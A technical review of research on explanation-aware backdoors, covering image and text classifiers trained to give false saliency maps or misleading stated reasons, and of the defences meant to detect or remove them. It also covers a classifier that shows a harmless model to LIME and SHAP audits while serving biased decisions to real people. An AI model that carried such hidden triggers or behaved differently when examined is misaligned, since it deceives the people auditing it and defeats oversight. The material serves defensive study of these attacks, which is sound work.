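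Berta and colleagues did not test explanation-aware attacks. Their distance would miss the manipulation by Viering and colleagues, which leaves the raw scores unchanged apart from rounding, but it could detect some others. For example, if an attacker adds 2 to both scores of a two-class model, turning (3, 1) into (5, 3), the probabilities stay the same but the distance from the original scores is 0.024. Whether this is large enough to detect depends on how much the scores of clean models normally differ.

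An authority could adapt the method by comparing saliency maps instead of class scores. The clean models would provide a baseline for how much maps vary between training runs, which a search for map-changing triggers lacks. If a model's maps highlighted the picture frame in every image, they would probably differ greatly from those of all the clean models. The authority would have to train the clean models, which Berta and colleagues estimate costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, but it could reuse them while the test task stayed secret. The comparison would miss a manipulation that appears only when a trigger is present, as would any check on ordinary images.

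## Detectors that rely on explanations themselves

SentiNet and Februus examine every input while the model is in use. Unlike a check on ordinary images, this covers any input that contains an attacker's trigger. Both defences locate the trigger with a saliency map, which tends to highlight the trigger of an ordinary backdoor.

The defender therefore doesn't need poisoned training data or any knowledge of what the trigger looks like. But both defences depend on the map being correct, and an explanation-preserving attack trains the model to produce an incorrect map.

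### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for small patches that push many different images into one class. SentiNet examines each input in four steps:

1. It cuts the image into segments, classifies each segment separately, and notes the two most confident classes other than the one predicted for the whole image.
2. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps the pixels that score at least 15% of the maximum. This region may include ordinary objects as well as a trigger, so SentiNet creates further candidate regions by subtracting the areas that support each of the other two classes.
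3. It pastes each candidate region onto clean test images and counts how many the model now assigns to the predicted class. It then fills the same region with random noise, pastes it again, and records the model's average confidence.
4. It compares these two numbers with those for clean inputs. A curve marks the edge of the normal range, and SentiNet flags any input that lies too far beyond it.

The third step uses noise as a control because a large region can change a prediction just by covering the object. Suppose a region containing a sticker changes the model's prediction to "speed limit" on 95 of 100 traffic sign images, while noise of the same shape leaves the model's confidence at 0.9. The sticker itself must have changed the predictions. If the noise had reduced the confidence to 0.4, the region might have changed them just by hiding the signs.

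On a backdoored face recogniser, SentiNet detected 99.2% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean images. On a backdoored traffic sign detector, it detected only 85.0% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. Chou and colleagues think this was because the second network's Grad-CAM maps were coarser, so the regions cut out with them probably included unrelated parts of the image. An imprecise map can therefore reduce SentiNet's accuracy even when nobody has tried to falsify it.

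Chou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about SentiNet and could design the patch to mislead Grad-CAM, but could not alter the model. The patch had to both fool the classifier and stay hidden from Grad-CAM. Even with the best balance between these aims, only about 10% of attempts achieved both. They concluded that attacking Grad-CAM would bring very little advantage, but this does not follow for an attacker who controls the model's training.

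### Februus

Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), cleans every image before the model classifies it, without trying to decide whether the image is an attack. This suits systems that cannot refuse an input, such as self-driving cars.

Februus computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and covers the highest-scoring region with a neutral colour. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then repaints that region. During training, one network fills random holes in clean images, which need no labels, while two others learn to distinguish the results from real images. One of the two takes the whole image as input, and the other takes only the repainted part. Without the repainting, covering the region lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

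The defender has to decide how much of the image to remove. Doan and colleagues chose the largest region that Februus could remove and repaint with a loss of accuracy below 2% on their own test images.

In tests on small photographs, two collections of traffic signs, and faces, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. It took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image, compared with about 2.5 seconds for SentiNet. Februus also worked fairly well on a backdoor that affected only some people's faces, reducing its success rate from 98% to 15%. Restricting a backdoor in this way often defeats Neural Cleanse.

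Unlike Chou and colleagues, Doan and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model to evade Grad-CAM. They penalised the strength of the map on triggered images of traffic signs. A weak penalty had little or no effect on Februus. A strong penalty reduced both accuracy and attack success, and the model's average confidence fell below 20%, which could itself alert a defender. The researchers considered this trade-off unavoidable for the attacker.

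Later results suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaded SentiNet with similar training that reduced accuracy by only 0.3%, and a more detailed study followed in 2023.

### Training the model to show the right map for the wrong prediction

In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger manipulated a ResNet20 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel white square with a black border, covering 1.6% of the image. They targeted simple gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which weights activation maps with LRP relevance scores instead of gradients.

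For an image $x$ with training label $y$, the attack minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x),r_x\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification error, $h(x)$ is the model's map, $r_x$ is the map the attacker wants, and $d$ measures the difference between them. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. For ordinary images, $y$ is the correct class and $r_x$ is the original model's map. The three attacks differ only in what they demand for triggered images:

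| Attack | Class for triggered images | Map for triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | the correct one | a fixed false map, such as a square |
| Dual | "automobile" | a square, a fixed random pattern, or the original map inverted |
| Explanation-preserving | "automobile" | the original model's map for the same image without the trigger |

Noppel and colleagues do not report a fooling success rate, because it would require a subjective threshold. They instead report the map error, which is the average difference between the actual and intended maps. The next table shows the results on triggered images for models trained with mean squared error as the measure $d$. The first number is accuracy for the prediction-preserving attack and attack success rate for the other two, and the second is the map error. The dual attack in the table uses the square.

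| Attack | Simple gradients | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | 81.6%; 0.120 | 89.3%; 0.043 | 88.8%; 0.057 |
| Dual | 100%; 0.031 | 100%; 0.029 | 100%; 0.029 |
| Explanation-preserving | 100%; 0.612 | 99.9%; 0.113 | 99.8%; 0.121 |

All nine models were between 90.9% and 91.7% accurate on ordinary images, so an accuracy test would hardly distinguish them from the original. Simple gradients were again the hardest explanation method to control. Under the prediction-preserving attack on them, the model was about ten percentage points less accurate on triggered images than on ordinary ones, and the explanation-preserving attack reproduced the original maps less closely. This difficulty doesn't help SentiNet or Februus, since both use Grad-CAM.

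### Both defences lose the trigger

Noppel and colleagues tested the two defences on an ordinary backdoor and on two explanation-preserving backdoors, one trained with mean squared error (MSE) and the other with DSSIM, a measure of visible structural difference. The SentiNet results in the table are for its usual threshold of 15%.

| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-preserving (MSE) | Explanation-preserving (DSSIM) |
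|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet: overlap between mask and trigger | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| SentiNet: distance between clean and triggered inputs | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SentiNet: accuracy in telling them apart | 99.4% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

In one example, the map for a triggered picture of a dog highlights the dog's head, as it would without the trigger, although the model now predicts "automobile". SentiNet therefore cuts out the wrong part of the image and never tests the trigger. Februus repaints the wrong part and leaves the trigger in place.

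The distance in the second row is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' distributions on SentiNet's two measurements. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.83, so the ordinary backdoor separated the groups completely. The explanation-preserving backdoors left them overlapping.

To measure accuracy, Noppel and colleagues replaced SentiNet's curve with a classifier trained on labelled clean and triggered inputs. This favours the defence, because a real defender would not have labelled triggered inputs. Accuracy was still at most 65% across five thresholds, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a test set of 160 inputs. Guessing would very rarely reach 65% on that many inputs, so a weak signal probably remained, but it is of little use to a defence that must judge every input.

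Februus performed worse here than in the tests by Doan and colleagues, even on the ordinary backdoor. It let 6.3% of attacks succeed, compared with 0.25% in their tests, and reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. Better settings might improve both figures, but they would not make a missing trigger appear in the map.

Noppel and colleagues' attack succeeded, but Doan and colleagues' own attempt to evade Grad-CAM did not. One possible reason is that Doan and colleagues tried to make the map vanish, while Noppel and colleagues let it highlight a normal part of the image. It may be harder to train a model to make a confident prediction with no supporting region. But Doan and colleagues reported similar trends when they moved the map away from the trigger or made it random, so differences in the training probably mattered too.

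### Detection without the map

These results show that a defence fails if it relies on an explanation that the attacker controls. Other methods might still detect the backdoor, such as a search for small patches, an analysis of activations or a check of the last layer, because the trigger makes the model classify nearly every image as "automobile".

SentiNet's pasting test might also work if something other than a saliency map chose the regions. On a 32 × 32 image, 49 overlapping 8 × 8-pixel windows are enough for at least one to contain the whole 4 × 4 trigger, wherever it is. Pasting each window onto 100 clean images would take 4,900 model runs per input. That is a lot of computation, but a falsified map could not hide the trigger. Nobody seems to have tried this on an explanation-aware attack, and it would not find a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a photo filter.

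Switching to another explanation method might help against an attacker who prepared only for Grad-CAM, but Noppel and colleagues also built models that fool all three methods at once. Adding noise to the input worked poorly as a defence because it damaged accuracy long before it disabled the trigger.

Noppel and colleagues did not test SentiNet or Februus on their other two attacks, so the following is inference. A dual attack should mislead both defences unless its false map highlights the trigger. A prediction-preserving attack should pass SentiNet even if the map highlights the trigger, because pasting this trigger onto other images does not change their class. Februus could help if the false map highlighted the trigger, because it would paint over the trigger, and a new map computed from the repainted image should be correct. An attacker could easily avoid this by choosing a false map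 that highlights a different area.

### Text classifiers that state their reasons

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) looks for backdoors in a language model using the reasons the model gives for its classifications. These reasons are text that the model generates, not feature attributions computed from its gradients or activations. The defender needs only the model's answers and 256 clean examples.

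Their main method, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{words}},\,G_{\text{clause}}\}$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the input. $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the summary's similarity to the closest clause of the input, with more weight on rare words. Suppose a film review complains that the plot drags and the jokes fall flat. If the model labels it negative and its summary repeats those complaints, the score is 0. If a trigger word makes the model label the review positive and summarise it as "a charming, clever comedy", no content word matches and the score is 1. The method flags a text when its score is unusually high compared with the scores of clean texts that received the same label.

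Liu and Zou tested two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on five datasets and four kinds of text trigger. Without a defence, at least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded. With Groundedness Drift, no more than 1.9% succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the method flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. The three exceptions all involved Qwen2.5 classifying news articles by topic, where 5.6%, 9.8% and 50.3% of attacks succeeded.

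An existing method that checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer did much worse, missing 42% to 100% of attacks. This makes sense because "a charming, clever comedy" is a good reason for a positive label, even though it does not describe the review.

In these tests, the attackers had manipulated only the labels. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5 on the news articles, Liu and Zou trained the model to give the attacker's label together with a misleading explanation that appeared to come from the text, much like an explanation-preserving attack on a saliency map. Groundedness Drift then missed 69% to 92% of attacks, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean texts.

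A second method, Unsupported Groundedness, recovered part of the loss. It prompts the model to quote its evidence, then to classify the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. It flags the input if these answers disagree with the original label in an unusual way. At the same false-alarm rate, 46% to 63% of attacks still got through, which Liu and Zou consider too many for an automatic filter. The method can need up to 12 queries per text. It also relies on the compromised model to check its own evidence, and the quotes may contain the trigger.

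All of these attacks force a wrong label. Liu and Zou did not test the closest counterpart to a prediction-preserving attack, a model that labels texts correctly but gives false reasons. Groundedness Drift could miss such a model if its reasons used words from the text, because the score does not measure whether those words influenced the label.

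## Cleaning a suspect model or its inputs

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor could clean the model anyway, or clean every image before running the model on it. Februus cleans images, but it uses a saliency map to choose what to repaint, and an attacker can falsify that map. Other cleaning methods need no map and remove neurons or image details that correct predictions hardly depend on, but this helps only if the false explanation depends on those neurons or details.

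### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, propose removing the neurons that a trigger uses. The user needs labelled clean data and follows four steps:

1. Run the clean data through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A neuron here means a whole activation map.
2. Remove the neurons one by one, starting with the least active.
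3. Stop when accuracy on clean data falls below a chosen limit.
4. Retrain the remaining network briefly on clean data.

The method assumes that the trigger activates its own neurons, which clean data hardly activate. If so, pruning has three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next respond only to the trigger, so removing them stops the attack without reducing accuracy. The last respond to clean inputs, so removing them lowers accuracy. In three backdoored networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply once Liu and colleagues had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

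Retraining without pruning is less reliable. Training updates a neuron's weights only if at least one input activates it, so retraining on clean data may not change the neurons that respond to the trigger. The table shows the attack success rates (%) for the three networks.

| Task and trigger | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 |
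| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs, a sticky note | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Fine-pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign attack was harder to remove because any wrong class counted as a success.

Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who makes the trigger use the same neurons as clean inputs. Pruning alone failed against this attack. In the face network, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning stopped the attack. Retraining matters most in this case because clean inputs activate the trigger's neurons, so training changes their weights. With both pruning and retraining, the attack success rate was 0% for faces and digits and 36.6% for traffic signs.

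### Pruning models with false saliency maps

Fang and Choromanska tested pruning on the same 24 bird and X-ray models they used for Activation Clustering. They removed neurons from the last hidden layer and plotted accuracy and the fooling success rate. A working defence would bring the fooling success rate to zero before accuracy fell, but pruning did not. For attacks that move the map to the image border, the rate stayed high as long as accuracy stayed high. For attacks that hide the most important pixels, removing more neurons sometimes raised the rate.

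They describe pruning but no retraining, so they seem to have tested only half of the method. Retraining on clean, correctly labelled data might also disrupt a false map, although the labels would not correct the map directly. Because the clean data contain no triggers, retraining corrects forced predictions indirectly too, by changing the neurons that the trigger relies on.

Six of the 24 models are also uninformative because their attacks target only VisualBackProp, which does not use the pruned layer.

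The rising rates may reflect damage from pruning rather than stronger attacks. An attack that hides the important pixels counts as successful if the map has low values where the original map was brightest, and pruning damage could also lower those values. *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports that pruned traffic sign classifiers have much sparser saliency maps than adversarially trained ones, and a sparser map could more easily meet this criterion. Pruning the original models and counting how many of their maps pass the same threshold would be a useful control.

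The Grad-CAM results are more informative because, in ResNet50 and DenseNet121, removing a neuron from the last hidden layer also removes its activation map from the explanation. The false explanations remained after neurons were removed, so they must have come from the other neurons in the layer, which ordinary images also use. Clustering had at least partly separated clean and triggered images in these models, so the trigger changed activations in this layer. It probably changed how strongly shared neurons responded, which Liu and colleagues had described as one way a backdoor can avoid using separate neurons. This supports Noppel's doubt that explanation-aware manipulations have distinctive trigger neurons.

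Fine-pruning is even less suited to permanent manipulations, which have no trigger and so may use neurons that are active on every image. The smiley that Viering and colleagues built into Grad-CAM came from an extra activation map with unusually large values. Fine-pruning starts with the least active neurons, so this map would probably be among the last it removes.

Nobody seems to have tested fine-pruning on dual or explanation-preserving attacks. It has a better chance there because the trigger forces a class, but the type of trigger matters. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tests fine-pruning on ordinary backdoors in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The attack success rate fell to 0.0% for a patch trigger, but was still 48.5% for a trigger that looks like a reflection and 99.5% for a translucent image. The photo filter and the Moiré pattern also cover the whole picture, so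 fine-pruning might have failed on them even if they had forced a class.

### Newer ways to clean a model

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, note that fine-pruning greatly reduces accuracy when the user has little clean data, and that it fails against adaptive attacks. To address these weaknesses, they first make the model unlearn its ordinary task by increasing its errors on a few clean examples. This leaves mostly the backdoor, which is then easier to find and prune. They tested the method against ten image attacks and six text attacks, using about 1% of the data as clean examples.

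All of these attacks force the model's predictions. If a trigger changes only the explanation, making the model unlearn its ordinary task will not expose a forced class, because there is none. An examiner could instead check how the trigger changes the saliency maps, but would first have to find the trigger.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) adds a retraining penalty that discourages activations from shifting towards those the trigger causes. The penalty itself does not require a wrong prediction, so it might work on false explanations if the user could estimate the direction of the shift.

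*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) also covers backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the model, for example by pruning it. A user who prunes a suspect model as a precaution could therefore activate such a backdoor.

No published work seems to test these newer methods on explanation-aware attacks. The closest evidence comes from *When the World Lies* (2026), which studies a backdoor without a target class. The attacked network is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change so that a controller can plan its actions. The controller completed 78% of its tasks without the trigger and 10.6% with it. After fine-pruning and three other repairs, it still completed no more than 10% of tasks with the trigger. The proposed reason is that these defences are designed for backdoors that occupy a small group of neurons. Backdoors that produce false explanations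 may not do so either.

### Smoothing the image

Cleaning the image instead of the model avoids the question of which neurons the attack uses. Fang and Choromanska tried total variation denoising, which smooths an image but keeps strong edges. In its usual form, it replaces image $x$ with the image $u$ that minimises

$$\sum_i|\nabla u_i|+\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i(u_i-x_i)^2$$

The first term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the second keeps the result close to the original. A smaller $\mu$ gives stronger smoothing, which should remove the faint stripes of a Moiré pattern but also blurs detail that the diagnosis may need. Fang and Choromanska chose a strength that kept AUROC at 0.80 or above.

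The table shows the fooling success rate (%) on X-rays with the pattern and AUROC on ordinary X-rays, each before and after denoising. The rates for attacks on all three explanation methods are averages.

| Attack | Fooling success, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, moved to border | 83.7 | 17.5 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| Grad-CAM, important pixels hidden | 88.0 | 53.8 | 0.828 | 0.810 |
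| Simple gradients, moved to border | 75.0 | 19.6 | 0.822 | 0.809 |
| Simple gradients, important pixels hidden | 63.1 | 27.1 | 0.831 | 0.814 |
| VisualBackProp, moved to border | 94.0 | 15.7 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| VisualBackProp, important pixels hidden | 99.2 | 73.7 | 0.836 | 0.810 |
| All three, moved to border | 92.1 | 30.0 | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| All three, important pixels hidden | 97.3 | 77.9 | 0.836 | 0.813 |

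For attacks that move the map to the border, denoising reduced success by about two thirds to five sixths. It reduced success much less for attacks that hide the important pixels, perhaps because their goal is easier to meet. The first kind succeeds only if the map closely matches the border, so a modest disturbance is enough to spoil it, while the second only needs to keep the highlight away from certain pixels.

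In the X-ray results, one defence cut the attack's success rate from 94.0% to 15.7% without any knowledge of the trigger. That is useful, even if it falls short of the complete removal Fang and Choromanska require. They conclude that denoising "cannot completely erase the attack effect" and that none of the defences they tested is effective, which is too harsh a summary of these results.

However, the lower rates do not prove that the maps became correct, because the map of a denoised image could highlight neither the border nor the diseased area. The loss in AUROC, between 0.013 and 0.026, also affects every patient, whether or not anyone has attacked their image.

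An attacker can also choose a trigger that smoothing does not remove, such as a colour filter, because smoothing does not restore the original colours. On the bird photographs, which used this trigger, denoising changed the fooling success rates for attacks on Grad-CAM by no more than 0.4 percentage points. It also lowered top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92–97% to 86–91%.

Adding noise to the image was a worse defence in the one published test, which Noppel reports in his thesis. In 2023, he and his colleagues added random noise to the inputs of a model with a dual backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack success rate didn't fall until 2.5. The explanations also stayed close to what the attacker wanted until the noise was strong. The trigger was a small, high-contrast square, which is probably easier to recognise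 through noise than the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

Noppel also describes stronger cleaning methods, which use generative models to reconstruct the whole image. He expects methods that don't rely on explanations to work against inputs altered to falsify an explanation, but leaves this question open. He warns that an attacker with access to the reconstruction model could target it as well.

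### Replacing batch normalisation

Kadir and colleagues designed the only cleaning method made specifically for explanation-aware backdoors. Their weight analysis suggested that the attacks partly reside in the batch normalisation layers. The defence discards these layers' stored mean and variance, along with the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, and uses channel-wise feature normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance from the images the user is currently processing. For $M$ images and a channel $c$ with height $H$ and width $W$,

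$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{MHW}\sum_{m,i,j}X_c[m,i,j],\qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{MHW}\sum_{m,i,j}\big(X_c[m,i,j]-\mu_c\big)^2$$

$$\hat X_c=\frac{X_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}$$

The user makes this change after receiving the model, without retraining it. The new layers apply both when the model predicts and when the explanation method runs.

A small invented example shows how channel-wise normalisation can remove a trigger's effect. Suppose a channel has the values 2 and 4 on a clean image, with a stored mean of 3 and a stored variance of 1. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, batch normalisation outputs −1 and 1. If a trigger adds 10 to the whole channel, the outputs become 9 and 11. Channel-wise normalisation uses the channel's mean on the triggered image alone, which is 13, so the outputs are −1 and 1 again. It also does not use any values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that the attacker has chosen.

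The next table shows results on triggered CIFAR-10 images for attacks trained with mean squared error, before and after the replacement. The map error is the average difference from the original model's map.

| Attack and explanation method | Attack success | Map error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving, simple gradients | – | 0.13 → 0.03 | 82% → 73% |
| Prediction-preserving, Grad-CAM | – | 0.33 → 0.05 | 89% → 85% |
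| Prediction-preserving, Relevance-CAM | – | 0.28 → 0.02 | 89% → 86% |
| Dual, simple gradients | 100% → 4% | 0.21 → 0.03 | 10% → 75% |
| Dual, Grad-CAM | 100% → 1% | 0.35 → 0.04 | 10% → 84% |
| Dual, Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 0.30 → 0.02 | 10% → 85% |
| Explanation-preserving, simple gradients | 100% → 3% | 0.01 → 0.03 | 10% → 41% |
| Explanation-preserving, Grad-CAM | 100% → 0% | 0.02 → 0.03 | 10% → 83% |
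| Explanation-preserving, Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 10% → 89% |

Kadir and colleagues report that, overall, attack success fell by about 99% and explanation error by 91%. The first figure matches the results for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM well. The second matches the results for many of the attacks trained with mean squared error, but not for those trained with DSSIM, a measure of structural difference. When prediction-preserving and dual attacks were trained with DSSIM, explanation error fell by only 56% to 75% with the two CAM methods and by about 20% with simple gradients.

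It is hard to judge how much the replacement reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because the tables list this accuracy only for the prediction-preserving attack. There, it is 91% before and after the replacement in every case. The lack of any loss is surprising because the replacement changes the output of every normalised layer. The cleaned models classified only 73% to 86% of triggered images correctly, although these images differ from ordinary ones only by a small patch.

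The defence works poorly on attacks that target simple gradients. On images of German traffic signs, the replacement reduced accuracy on triggered images from 80% to 10% after a prediction-preserving attack, and an explanation-preserving attack still succeeded on 57% of images. Kadir and colleagues attribute these failures to the instability of simple gradients, which could explain poor maps but not wrong predictions. The replacement can also damage the maps of ordinary images. With the DSSIM version of the dual attack on simple gradients, the error of these maps rose from 0.22 to 0.40.

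For comparison, Kadir and colleagues trained models with Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU unit:

$$\mathrm{Softplus}(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how closely the curve follows ReLU, and is unrelated to the shift in batch normalisation. Smooth units make gradients change gradually between similar inputs, so small changes to an image have less effect on its explanation. With $\beta=5$, dual and explanation-preserving backdoor attacks still succeeded on 93% to 100% of triggered images.

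The map errors are harder to interpret because the attacked Softplus models performed badly in general. Under the prediction-preserving attack, they classified only 10% to 38% of triggered images correctly, and even the maps of ordinary images had errors of up to 0.48. Softplus clearly failed to prevent forced predictions, but models that worked properly would have given a fairer comparison of the explanations.

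### Batches and attackers who expect the replacement

The replacement makes each result depend on the other images in the batch. Kadir and colleagues tested different batch sizes on one model with a dual attack. The attack success rate was negligible even with a single image, but larger batches reduced the map error, and accuracy was adequate only with more than five images. A hospital examining one X-ray would therefore have to process it with at least five other images, and choosing different ones could change the saliency map.

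*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) tested the use of current-batch statistics as a defence against tampered inputs. This made the network more robust, but the researchers rejected the defence because large batches may not be available when the model is in use.

The mix of images in a batch could also matter. Suppose the triggered image in the example above is in a batch with nine clean ones. The channel's mean is now 4 and its standard deviation about 3.2. The trigger stands out again, because the triggered image's outputs are about 2.5 and 3.2, while those of the clean images are about −0.6 and 0. This calculation covers only one imaginary channel, but it suggests that a test in which every image has the trigger could overestimate how well the defence works. Kadir and colleagues do not report results for mixed batches.

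Noppel objects that the defence changes the model's architecture, so the user must test its accuracy again. The method works by replacing batch normalisation, so it can't be applied to networks without it, where the same attacks also succeed. Kadir and colleagues leave such networks to future work.

Kadir and colleagues considered two attackers who try to avoid the defence. The first changes only the core weights, which ruins accuracy on ordinary images. The second trains the attack with channel-wise normalisation already in place, and accuracy with the original batch normalisation is about as low as for the first. Replacing batch normalisation with channel-wise normalisation raised average accuracy to only 37.5% for the first attacker and 47.4% for the second, so they conclude that neither attack is viable.

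These tests do not cover an attacker who trains the model to keep its accuracy and its false explanations under both kinds of normalisation. Noppel's question about an attacker who anticipates the defence was therefore still open in 2026, and there seems to be no later test. *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also works with batch normalisation but addresses ordinary backdoors.

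## Checks designed for explanations

An examiner can test whether an explanation is false by comparing it with other explanations or with the model's own predictions. Replacing the model's normalisation layers may correct a false explanation, but it does not show whether the explanation was false. Because the comparison does not depend on the attack forcing a particular prediction, it could in principle catch attacks that trigger searches miss because they leave predictions unchanged.

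### Agreement between explanation methods

The easiest check is to run a second explanation method, since an attacker who prepared for one may have ignored the others. To test this, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) trained models to produce a false map on triggered images under one method, then explained the same images with other methods. The table shows the mean squared error between each map and the false one, so a low number means the attack worked.

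| Examiner's method | Attack on simple gradients | Attack on Grad-CAM | Attack on Relevance-CAM | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.120 | 2.315 | 2.310 | 0.050 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.517 | 0.043 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Relevance-CAM | 1.613 | 0.350 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

Attacks on a single explanation method mostly failed against the others, though they transferred to some extent between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which both weight activation maps. But an attacker who trained a model to fool all three methods succeeded. Six models trained this way had accuracies of 87% to 96% on ordinary images, compared with 91.9% for the original model.

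Noppel and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot know which explanation method the examiner will use and probably cannot prepare for all of them. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, put the number of methods at 150 or more. An examiner therefore has an advantage when picking methods at random, but loses it by always using the same popular pair.

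The harder problem is that explanation methods also disagree about models that haven't been manipulated. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain one prediction by an ordinary neural network for diabetes. Simple gradients ranked a score for family history highest, while SHAP ranked glucose highest. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for it. An examiner who took disagreement as proof of manipulation would have rejected this model. Nobody seems to have measured how many unmanipulated models would fail such a test.

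For triggered attacks, the examiner also needs an image that contains the trigger. A second explanation method might then expose an explanation-preserving attack by highlighting the trigger, although the table covers only attacks that keep the prediction correct. The examiner doesn't need such an image for permanent manipulations, but two methods can agree even when the model has been manipulated. For example, Heo and colleagues' attack on LRP also fooled simple gradients for most images.

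### Averaging over noisy copies

An examiner can also keep the same explanation method and smooth its maps with SmoothGrad:

$$h_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the random noise added to each of the $n$ copies.

Noppel and colleagues tried this with 50 noisy copies against a dual attack on simple gradients. The error of the false map rose by 0.112, a small increase compared with the errors above 2 in the table. The 50 copies also required 50 times as much computation.

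Once the attacker prepared for SmoothGrad, the small benefit disappeared. Dual and explanation-preserving attacks made the model predict the chosen class on every triggered image. In prediction-preserving and dual attacks, the explanation maps matched the false map with errors of about 0.01. The prediction-preserving models classified about 89% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82% in the same study's attack on simple gradients, so SmoothGrad was easier to falsify than the method it was supposed to protect.

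This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, who found that falsifying SmoothGrad greatly reduced the accuracy of VGG19. But they wanted false maps for all images, in a large network trained on ImageNet, whereas Noppel and colleagues needed them only for images with a trigger, in a small network. Noppel and colleagues' attack did change the maps of ordinary images, which differed from the original model's by 0.17 to 0.22, but an examiner would need the original model to notice.

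### A classifier that recognises an examination

Comparing methods works less well if they share a weakness. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, and Slack and colleagues built a classifier that tries to recognise these inputs. If $f$ is a biased model and $\psi$ a harmless one, the combined classifier is

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

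Real people get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, $f$ decides by race alone and LIME gives race a weight of −0.42. After the manipulation, LIME gives race a weight of 0 and an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.42.

Slack and colleagues tested the classifier on COMPAS, on crime figures for American communities and on German credit records. The table shows how often the manipulation moved the sensitive feature out of the top rank when $\psi$ used a single feature. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased model.

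| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Same decision (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifier built to fool LIME reproduced every decision of the biased model. The one built to fool SHAP changed 9% to 25% of them, presumably because it misclassified some real records as artificial. An examiner who had the biased model could notice these changes, but the owner has good reason to withhold it.

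The attack depends on how well the classifier recognises artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of artificial inputs the classifier finds with how often it is right when it flags one. LIME ranked race first until the score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually.

Changing LIME's settings did not help an examiner, but running SHAP as well would have exposed the attack built for LIME. Attacks built for SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too.

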